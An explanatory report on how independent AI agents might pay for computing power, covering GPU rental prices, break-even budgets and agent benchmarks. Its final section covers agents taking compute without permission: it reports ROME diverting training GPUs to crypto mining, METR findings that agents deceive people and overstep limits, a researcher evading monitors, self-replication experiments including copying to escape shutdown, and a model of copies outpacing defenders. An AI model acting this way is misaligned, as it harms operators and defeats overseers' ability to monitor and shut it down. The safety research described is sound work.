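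This is still the easiest way for an unknown buyer to rent a GPU directly, provided it passes any identity check. Smaller cloud companies rent out single GPUs by the hour. The largest ones are harder to rent from. *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026*, a price comparison by the hosting company Cantech, notes that Amazon and Google both require customers to get a quota, which is approval for a certain amount of capacity, before renting H100 machines. It lists both companies' H100s only in machines of eight, far more than a small agent needs.

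### Buying from a model provider

Most agents pay a model provider by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. When chips run short, the provider has to decide whose requests to process first.

Providers have mostly divided computing power through rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time. Belt and Thomas describe how providers responded to shortages by tightening these limits, delaying requests or slowing the service, while subscribers kept paying the same flat fee.

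Because of the SpaceX agreement, Anthropic raised its usage limits on the day of the announcement. According to The Decoder, a customer on the lowest tier could previously send Claude Opus 30,000 tokens a minute, compared with 2 million for one on the highest tier listed. The new limits were 500,000 and 10 million. Small customers gained the most in proportion, as the top tier's allowance fell from about 67 times the bottom tier's to 20 times. The agreement between two large companies therefore allowed an independent agent on the lowest tier to send nearly 17 times as much text.

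Customers generally reach a higher tier by spending more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold priority service, which gives customers who pay extra or commit in advance a better chance of a prompt answer at busy times. Both have also sold batch processing at a discount for work that can wait up to a day. An agent with very little money but no deadlines could do fairly well with the batch service.

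All these customers also compete with the provider's own researchers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, but it doesn't disclose how it decides who gets what.

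This stage is the most open, because unknown buyers can usually enter with a payment card and a few dollars. But they start with the lowest limits, and the provider can close their accounts.

Providers are beginning to ration computing power more by price. In April 2026 Anthropic started moving business customers from flat subscriptions to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for every token, and OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding tool. Belt and Thomas expect some providers to also charge more at busy times, as wholesale electricity markets do. An agent that could work overnight would then pay less than a customer-service agent that has to answer at nine in the morning.

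### What an hour costs

GPU rents rose during 2026 after a long fall. Belt and Thomas put the hourly price of an H100 at about $8 at its early 2024 peak, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis found a similar recovery in one-year contracts, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rents for some other chips rose much faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100.

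The level of prices in late 2026 is harder to establish than the direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the H100 in mid-October at $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and $3.53 in the preliminary median of advertised prices. The gap is wider for the B200. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news report from the summer, gives $5.50 to $5.80, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 on 28 November. Prices may well have risen in between, but the November figure is an "implied" price and not necessarily what customers paid, so the two aren't directly comparable.

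At $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs about $2,000 a month to run continuously. Older chips are cheaper. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found that the median posted price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about $770 a month. The newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 over the same period. An agent that needs only a small open-weight model can use older chips, so it has avoided most of the increase.

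Several of the most useful figures are not public. There is no published figure for the share of all GPU-hours that sellers commit under long contracts or sell as spot capacity. Large customers negotiate prices privately and, according to Belt and Thomas, rarely pay the listed prices. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, redacted the total of its commitments in October. Outside estimates of what it might spend range from $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $807 billion (MarketWatch), partly because they count different things.

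### How far does new demand move the price?

Suppose a large number of independent agents started renting GPUs. A standard approximation gives the effect on the price:

**Price rise (%) ≈ added demand (% of the quantity traded) ÷ (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)**

Elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when its price rises by 1%. If the supply elasticity is 0.5, sellers offer 0.5% more GPU-hours when the price rises by 1%. If the demand elasticity is −0.5, buyers want 0.5% fewer. The formula uses the demand elasticity without its minus sign. The formula works because the price has to rise until the extra supply plus the amount buyers give up equals the new demand.

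Suppose the world has 100,000 GPUs and new buyers want 1,000 of them, or 1%. If every GPU is on the market and the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 1, the price rises by about 1%. If long contracts cover 90,000 of the GPUs, only 10,000 are left on the spot market. The new buyers then want 10% of the GPUs traded there, so the spot price rises by about 10%.

| Capacity on the market | Added demand as a share of it | Price rise if elasticities sum to 1 | Price rise if they sum to 0.5 |
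|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 GPUs | 1% | About 1% | About 2% |
| 10,000 GPUs | 10% | About 10% | About 20% |

The one-tenth share and the elasticities are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The true elasticities may well sum to less than 1 over a few weeks, because nobody can build a data centre that quickly. SemiAnalysis also argues that demand is relatively inelastic for now, since companies that get five to ten times their money back from AI tools won't stop using them when rents rise. Subletting would raise the sum by letting reserved GPUs back onto the market. The approximation also works only for fairly small changes and assumes that the price can move. If on-demand sellers keep their prices fixed, some buyers go without.

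Spot prices can move quickly. Tunguz, an investor who follows one of the price indexes, reports that the B200's price rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. He links the jumps to the release of new AI models, which is plausible, but he only shows that the two coincided.

Independent agents would have to be very numerous to have this kind of effect. By Epoch AI's estimates, five leading AI developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 61,000 GPUs, which is what roughly 7,700 agents would use if each rented a machine with eight H100s for about $16,000 a month. A single AI laboratory could add as much demand with one contract. SemiAnalysis says laboratories were already turning to shorter contracts to supplement their long-term capacity, so for now organisations are much more likely to raise prices for independent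 agents than agents are to raise prices for organisations.

A company with reserved capacity would barely notice either. Say it has 1,000 GPUs at a fixed $2.00 an hour until the end of 2027. If the spot price rises by 10%, its bill is still $2,000 an hour. It might even benefit if its contract lets it sublet unused GPUs. It pays more only if it needs additional machines, or when the contract ends and the seller sets a new price. UDN similarly reports that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than the spot price. If this company renewed at $2.74, its bill would rise by 37%, possibly long after the buyers who caused the increase had left.

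### Programs that bid for processor time

Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed a different way to divide computing power long before commercial clouds existed. *Markets and Computation* describes "agoric" systems, named after the agora, the marketplace of an ancient Greek city, in which programs would own computing resources, trade them and sell services to each other. A program would have to earn money through useful work to keep paying for its processor time.

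In a companion paper, they suggested how the processor might choose between programs. Each program's bid would rise automatically while it waited, and faster if its work was urgent. A program with little money could start with a low bid and still get a turn eventually. They also proposed charging programs rent for storage and evicting those that didn't pay.

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a system that auctioned short slices of idle time on a network of office workstations. Programs submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. A program gained nothing by bidding less than a slice was worth to it, because its bid affected whether it won but not the price it paid. A program could also pass some of its money to smaller programs it started on other machines. In the experiments, programs received processor time roughly in proportion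 to their funding.

In Spawn, a newcomer with enough money could win the next slice, whereas today most of the good machines are committed for months or years. A rise in demand also affected every bidder, instead of falling mainly on the minority without contracts. But no program in Spawn could be sure of having a processor an hour later. AI companies pay to avoid that risk because, as Belt and Thomas explain, too little capacity might leave them unable to train their next model or serve new customers.

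Spawn also had an easier problem. It divided up spare time on workstations already bought for other purposes, while today's sellers have to borrow billions of dollars to build data centres and need customers who will commit to paying for them. The nearest modern equivalent was Amazon's spot market, which opened in 2009 as an auction for unused capacity. Amazon later dropped the bidding and began setting prices based on longer-term supply and demand. More recently, SF Compute has built a marketplace where customers can buy time on GPU clusters and resell what they don't need, which is closer to what Miller and Drexler had in mind.

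## Can an independent agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

An agent with low running costs that sells something simple could plausibly pay for itself for a while, but there is still no checkable record of one doing so for months without help. AI models can complete a growing share of paid freelance projects. They are less consistent at other parts of running a business, such as finding customers, refusing dishonest charges and dropping a failing job before it uses up their money.

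### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues treat an agent as self-funding when it meets this condition:

**Expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud hosting + transactions + failed attempts**

Both sides cover the same period, such as a day or a week. Expected revenue is income weighted by how likely it is, so a one-in-four chance of a $100 job counts as $25.

Inference is the cost of model calls, or of GPU time if the agent runs its own model. Tools are outside services that charge for use, such as a search engine or a data feed. Cloud hosting is rent for the server and storage that hold the agent's program and memory. Transaction costs are the fees for moving money, here mainly cryptocurrency fees. Failed attempts are the model calls and tool use that the agent wastes when it has to try again.

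The cost of failed attempts is easy to underestimate. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, the blogger artlu describes asking an agent program to process one large text file. The job never finished, and artlu found another way to do it. But the program kept retrying in the background for about a week, which cost a couple of hundred dollars.

Qu and colleagues mention a running cost of about $1 an hour and an income of about $200 a week. These figures are enough for an illustrative budget.

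| Illustrative budget | Cost per day | Income per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failed attempts | $24.00 | $28.57 | $4.57 surplus |
| Failed attempts add 25% to costs | $30.00 | $28.57 | $1.43 loss |

The surplus disappears once failed attempts add more than about 19%.

The two figures describe different systems, so they are not evidence that any agent has made $4.57 a day. The $1 is a reported hourly cost for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese language model, in certain configurations, and it probably leaves out some other costs. The $200 comes from a developer, Benavides, who reported in 2025 that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned that much within a week. That is only one week's revenue, at about 10 cents a post before costs.

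An agent that ran its own model would have even less money to spare. One of the older GPUs, at about $770 a month, would take roughly $25 a day of the $28.57. The OpenClaw assistant, however, costs only $42 a month, or $1.40 a day, so an agent that does very little would need few sales to cover its costs.

### Why an agent needs reserves

An agent has to pay its bills even in weeks when it earns nothing. In the illustrative budget, a week's bills come to $168, so the agent would need about 37 days of normal surplus to recover from one week without income. If its customers or a platform paid monthly, it would need $720 to cover its bills until the first payment.

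Qu and colleagues say that agents should keep reserves for this reason, but their condition compares only averages. An agent whose average income exactly equalled its costs would meet the condition and still go broke eventually, because at some point a run of bad weeks would exceed its savings. A standard approximation gives the chance that an agent with a positive average surplus will ever run out:

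**Chance of running out ≈ e^(−2 × average surplus × reserve ÷ variance of the surplus)**

Here e is about 2.718, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far the surplus typically strays from its average. Suppose the surplus averages $32 a week, as in the first row of the table, with a standard deviation of $150. An agent with $200 in reserve has about a 57% chance of eventually running out. It needs about $1,050, more than six weeks of costs, to bring that chance below 5%.

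The approximation assumes that one bad week doesn't make another more likely and that the agent's business never gets worse. Both are optimistic for an agent that depends on one website's rules. Somebody will probably have to give a new agent a fairly large sum at launch, even if its business is sound.

### Can agents do work that clients would pay for?

The best evidence on this comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses real projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 240 of them, with a median price of $200 and a mean of $632.60. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

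Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in the original test, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues cite that result, now well out of date, as a reason to doubt that agents can support themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise is probably due to better equipment, as the newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Newer models have come out since, so today's best score may well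 be higher.

The table uses these results for a rough break-even test. It compares each agent's automation rate, multiplied by the mean price, with the most that the agent was allowed to spend.

| Model | Automation rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About $100 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | About $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | About $40 | $50 |

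The agents' actual costs were lower than the caps, which the Center for AI Safety set high enough for most projects to finish. But their income could be lower too if they succeeded mostly on cheap projects. At the median price, Fable 5 would earn an average of only about $32 per attempt. An agent that accepted every job might therefore make a small profit or a loss, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to show which.

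An agent would do much better if it took only the jobs it could finish well. In the early tests, agents succeeded mostly at audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Choosing short jobs wouldn't help, because the newer models did no worse on projects that took humans longer.

However, the Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent. It also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. An agent that relied on similar judgement would deliver a lot of work that clients would reject.

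Freelance projects with a complete brief are also easier than most jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that because the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI has since tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. An employer might find work that is two-thirds right useful, because somebody can fix the rest, but a client who has hired an independent agent has no reason to pay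 for it.

### Agents that run a business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a model can manage a whole business by having it stock and price a simulated vending machine over a long period. Even models that usually made money had some runs in which they misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. People restocked the shelves, and most of the customers were employees. The first trial lost money, partly because the agent sold items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A second phase with newer models did better.

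The simulations have become more demanding since then. In *DeliveryBench* (2025), agents work as couriers in a simulated city and try to maximise their profit. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), an agent runs a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days. Its profit is its revenue minus the cost of stock, fixed daily expenses, spoilage and interest on late payments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made an average profit of $15,925 over three runs, and GPT-6 Astra made $14,369. Astra sold more coffee but had a smaller profit margin.

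These profits don't include the models' own running costs, which *CoffeeBench* lists separately as $42 for Sonnet 5.5 and $116 for Astra. Subtracting these costs makes little difference only because the simulated business is so large. If the business were a hundredth of the size but needed the same amount of inference, Sonnet 5.5 would be left with about $117 and Astra with about $28.

Inference makes up a far larger share of the cost when an agent does small pieces of research. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models answer 76 financial questions using data that the models bought with real cryptocurrency. Inference accounted for between 58% and 99.9% of total cost. Claude Fable 5.2, which gave the best answers, spent less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on inference. It would have to charge more than $2.20 an answer to make a profit. Only 43 of its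 76 answers passed, so if clients paid only for those, it would have to charge about $3.90 for each.

Qu and colleagues complained in April 2026 that no thorough test measured income and running costs together. Newer tests only partly fill this gap. *CoffeeBench* records both, but its income is simulated. Chen and colleagues count real costs but have no paying customers.

### Customers, payment and fraud

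The Remote Labor Index does not test whether an agent can find customers. Its projects came with a client and an agreed price, and Scale Labs excluded work that required direct contact with the client. An independent agent has to persuade a stranger to hire it, often with no work history.

It may be getting slightly easier for an independent agent to earn enough to pay for its own computing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the types of work most exposed to language models. The hourly rate became a more useful predictor, and demand shifted towards cheaper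 freelancers.

A newcomer that can work cheaply benefits when clients care more about price and less about reputation. But demand for this work also fell by about 7%, and an agent that wins jobs by charging less earns less from each one. A good reputation also keeps most of its value after a drop of 7.8%.

Agents can also have trouble getting paid. Qu and colleagues point out that agents struggle to use ordinary banks because they have no legal identity. Agents can receive cryptocurrency, which some model providers and cloud companies accept, but only from customers willing to pay that way. An agent can also give customers the wrong payment details. In Project Vend, the agent told customers for a while to send money to an account it had made up.

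Once an agent has money, others may try to cheat it. Chen and colleagues also gave their 12 models 80 purchasing tasks in which simulated sellers sometimes overcharged or asked for a second payment. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trick at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the models had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, the more profitable of the two coffee roasters, paid every time.

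Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment errors, so the best models can already avoid these particular tricks. The models that an agent with little money would be likely to use did worse. Of the 26 tasks designed to trick the models, GPT-6 Luna, whose inference cost only about 1.5 cents per research question, passed two, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 passed 12. An agent that saves money by using a cheaper model can then lose it to dishonest sellers, although a fairly simple program could catch many of the tricks by comparing each bill with the listed price and past receipts.

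Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the service they used to run the models. They tested each model only once per task, with very small sums, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern.

### An agent with no spending limit

An agent can also spend far beyond its budget without anyone cheating it. In May 2026, somebody gave an agent full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and told it to map DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the episode began on 9 May, when the agent introduced itself and asked the network's administrators to register it.

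According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, as well as other cloud services. It then set up the whole system repeatedly, adding another set of machines to the bill each time. Members of the network estimated a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

The operator's account comes from messages that Lan Tian collected. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls on what agents can do, quotes a note in which the operator told the network that the agent was off because it cost too much and had put "much charges on card". An email requesting cryptocurrency donations, sent to the network's mailing list about an hour later, gave the bill as $6,531.30. The operator later blamed the repeated setups for the bill and said that AWS had reduced it to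 $1,894. Kelly notes that outsiders can't check these messages. It is also unclear whether the operator had set any spending alerts.

An alert might have come too late anyway, because AWS updates its budget figures at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. Software executives can also be surprised by a bill. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, discovered over dinner that his weekend coding session had cost $1,000, charged automatically to his card.

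The AWS agent belonged to its operator, who paid the bill and could switch it off. An independent agent with a prepaid wallet couldn't have run up the same debt, but it would soon have run out of money. If the AWS agent spent $6,531 evenly over a day, it spent about $270 an hour, which would use up the $1,050 reserve from the earlier example in less than four hours. At a surplus of $4.57 a day, an independent agent would need almost four years to earn back the original bill and about 14 months to earn back the reduced one.

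The most reliable protection is a limit that takes effect before the money is spent. Kelly mentions quotas and permissions that make AWS immediately refuse a request for more machines. A developer could also build a daily spending cap into an independent agent's wallet before leaving the agent to run. But the agent might need to exceed the cap to take a profitable job, and an agent that could rewrite its own code might be able to remove the cap.

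### Falling prices and growing bills

The price of inference has fallen quickly. Kelly quotes estimates from Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Kelly also quotes a rougher estimate of 5 to 10. If the whole $24 a day in the illustrative budget went on inference, a fivefold fall in price would cut it to $4.80.

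However, agents use many more tokens on longer tasks. At each step, a model normally rereads its context, which includes the instructions, earlier results and other text it needs. AWS warns that the customer pays for every token in the context again on each later call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model has read 55,000 tokens in total after 10 steps and about 5 million after 100 steps, which is about 92 times as many. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently read, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't remove it.

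The newest models don't always cost less per token either. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian article, reports that Astra launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, about 2.5 times the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, found that Astra took 24 turns to complete a typical work task and Sol took 45, though Astra scored slightly lower on those tasks. If every turn used the same number of tokens, Astra would cost about a third more per task. If each turn added the same amount of text and the model reread everything so far, reading would cost about 28% less with Astra. An agent trying to save money therefore has to compare the cost of finished tasks.

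An independent agent could benefit from falling prices by continuing to use an older model. But its customers and competitors could buy the same model, so customers would probably pay less for its blog posts or summaries. If its income also fell to a fifth, the agent in the illustrative budget would earn $5.71 a day and spend $4.80, and its daily surplus would shrink from $4.57 to 91 cents.

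## Can an agent obtain and keep computing power without permission?

An independent agent would avoid its largest cost by taking computing power instead of buying it. AI agents have already used other people's chips and servers without permission, but no known agent has kept enough of them to run its own model for long.

An organisation's own agent can divert chips it already has access to, which makes it an out-of-scope agent. An agent can also break into somebody else's machines. Diversion is easier because the agent starts with access, but the organisation still owns the chips and can take them back. An agent whose model runs on outsiders' machines could outlast the organisation that launched it.

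### Diverting an organisation's own chips

The clearest case of diversion involves ROME, a model that researchers working with Alibaba trained to write software and carry out other long tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the first sign of trouble came when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

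The agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given somebody a way past the firewall. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, so they compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

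No prompt had asked for mining, and the tasks didn't require it. The researchers attribute it to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of an agent using tools freely while the training optimised its performance. That explanation seems incomplete, because mining didn't help the agent finish its tasks and it's unclear why the training would have encouraged it. They also don't say how much GPU time the mining used or who would have received the coins.

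Mining makes money only if the results are sent outside the company, so a firewall has a good chance of catching it. An agent that used diverted chips to run more agents inside the same company might produce no unusual outside traffic. METR, whose staff later investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined that possibility in February and March 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

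According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. An unauthorised deployment would therefore be more likely to start as a shortcut on a difficult task than as an attempt to survive.

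METR also tested how easily an agent could get past a company's monitoring by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so hiding such a plan would be much harder for them than for a person.

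All of this assumes that the company is looking for the agent. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so several days can pass before anyone starts a high-priority shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That could remove much of the delay. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

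### Copying a model onto outsiders' machines

An agent that breaks into a server still depends on whoever runs its model, unless it can set up a working copy of a model there. Several research groups have tested whether AI systems can do this.

Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a machine they could already reach (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Both machines were containers (isolated environments) on the same physical server. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could install and start a copy of itself once it had access to another machine.

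In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave AI agents the address of a deliberately vulnerable server and told them to break in and install a running model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%.

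The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights because they were available only through a paid service. Instead, they installed an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. A closed model that used this method would leave a different and probably less capable model running on the new machine.

The Qwen models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19%, but it refused 77 of 124 runs, so its overall success rate was about 7%. Refusals offer limited protection with open-weight models because anyone can remove them by retraining the model.

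Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Copying was much less reliable in repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, where the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three stages.

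In another experiment, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told 21 model variants to keep a service running on a cluster while an outside process kept deleting the service's copies. Adding copies to the original group helped only briefly, because the process kept shrinking that group. To keep the service running, the agent had to create a separate group that the process wasn't targeting.

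Only seven of the 21 variants ever did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in 70% of its runs. A small Mistral model created new copies in every run but always put them in the original group. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

| Experiment | Setting | Success | What the real world would add |
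|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Containers on one server, with access to the target | 11 of 32 systems | Getting access to a suitable machine |
| Air and colleagues, one copy | A vulnerable server at a known address | 0% to 81%, depending on the model | Security defences and a search for targets |
| Air and colleagues, chain of copies | Four rented machines in four countries | Three copies in a row in one demonstration | The same obstacles at every step |
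| Liu and colleagues | A cluster that the agent could manage | 7 of 21 variants escaped at least once | Limits on the agent's permissions and a defender who reacts |

Air and colleagues list the ways their test setup helped the agents. Each server had a single, simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. It stored its login details where real web applications rarely expose them, and it had a GPU with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, poorly protected GPU servers, but they didn't test whether an agent could do this.

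In most of the experiments, the agents were also told to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues did report cases in which a system learned of a planned shutdown during an unrelated task and copied itself without an explicit instruction. But Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

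### Rivals on the same machine

An agent that gets into a badly protected server may find other intruders there. For years, criminals have broken into cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency, and their programs commonly look for rival miners and shut them down. When two miners share a processor equally, removing one roughly doubles the other's income. Some mining programs also fix the weakness they came in through, which keeps the next group out.

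This is a fairly close precedent for direct competition over computing power. The programs don't trade or negotiate, and the machine's owner pays for the electricity whichever of them wins. Pan and colleagues saw hints of similar behaviour in experiments where some AI systems killed conflicting processes to get their copies running.

A language model would be even harder to run alongside the owner's work. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes of memory, so two don't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. A mining program might only slow the owner's work, but a large model could stop it, and the owner would soon notice. An intruding model would be less likely to be noticed on idle GPUs. Belt and Thomas found that some companies leave most of their GPU time unused, but a model running on a supposedly idle machine would still show up in any record of GPU use.

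### Copies have to start faster than defenders remove them

A simple model shows when a population of copies can last. It gives every copy the same constant chance of copying itself and the same constant chance of removal:

**Expected copies after t days = starting copies × e^((b − d) × t)**

Here b is the number of new copies that each copy starts per day, and d is the removal rate per copy per day. If b is larger than d, the expected population grows.

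If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, then on average each copy starts a new one every five days and lasts ten days, so it starts two copies in its lifetime. The expected population doubles every 6.9 days, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by b − d (0.1).

A line that begins with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, because defenders may remove the first copy before it has made another. The next event is a removal with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, and a new copy with probability two thirds. After a new copy starts, the line dies out only if both copies' lines do. If q is the chance that a line from one copy dies out, then:

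**q = 1/3 + (2/3) × q²**

The equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is the answer when copying is faster than removal. More generally, the chance is d ÷ b.

Most of the lines that fail do so early. About 39% have died out after 10 days and 49% after 30. At 30 days, the average is about 20 copies across all lines and about 39 among the survivors. Starting with ten copies instead of one cuts the chance of extinction to about one in 1,000. The first few days are therefore the defenders' best opportunity, unless somebody deliberately launches many copies at once.

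If the removal rate rises to 0.3, the expected population halves every 6.9 days and every line eventually dies out. A population of 1,000 would fall to an expected one copy after about 69 days. Defenders don't need to find every copy immediately, as long as they keep removing copies faster than new ones start.

Each copy in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. If the chance of detection stayed constant and defenders removed copies as soon as they detected them, they would remove about 7% of copies a day. To keep the number of copies steady, each would have to make another about every two weeks. At a 33% success rate, it would need to find a suitable server, as easy to hijack as those in the experiments, roughly every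 five days. Nobody has shown how often an agent could do that, and the ten-day median covers intrusions of all kinds, not hijacked GPU servers in particular.

### Why the rates would change

Constant rates are unrealistic, partly because targets run out. Suppose an agent can break into only 1,000 suitable servers. The population in the first example would reach that number in about 69 days if it kept doubling at the same rate, but growth would slow well before then because more attempts would hit servers that copies already occupied. Defenders would also learn from the copies they caught, repair the weakness those copies had used and search for the same signs elsewhere.

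Changes in the copies could have the opposite effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that evade detection better, earn money more efficiently or resist interference would replace the less capable ones. This selection requires differences that new copies inherit. Exact copies of the same model and instructions would have few such differences, but an agent that edits its own instructions could create them.

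A more cautious agent might also last longer. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped control, predicts that some early attempts to gain power will leave obvious traces. It suggests that a more capable agent might pace its activity to avoid attention. But an agent that waits longer between break-ins also starts fewer copies. If caution halved both the rate at which copies are started and the rate at which they are lost, the chance of extinction would stay the same and the population would grow half as fast.

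The assumption that defenders remove each copy independently of the others is probably the least realistic. Copies that share a wallet, a cloud provider or a software weakness could all stop at once. If such a shared shutdown has a 1% chance of happening each day, a population has at most a 37% chance of lasting 100 days, however large it is. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models that kept adding copies to the original group had this problem, because every new copy faced the same threat as the others.

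### Does anything rule out large-scale replication?
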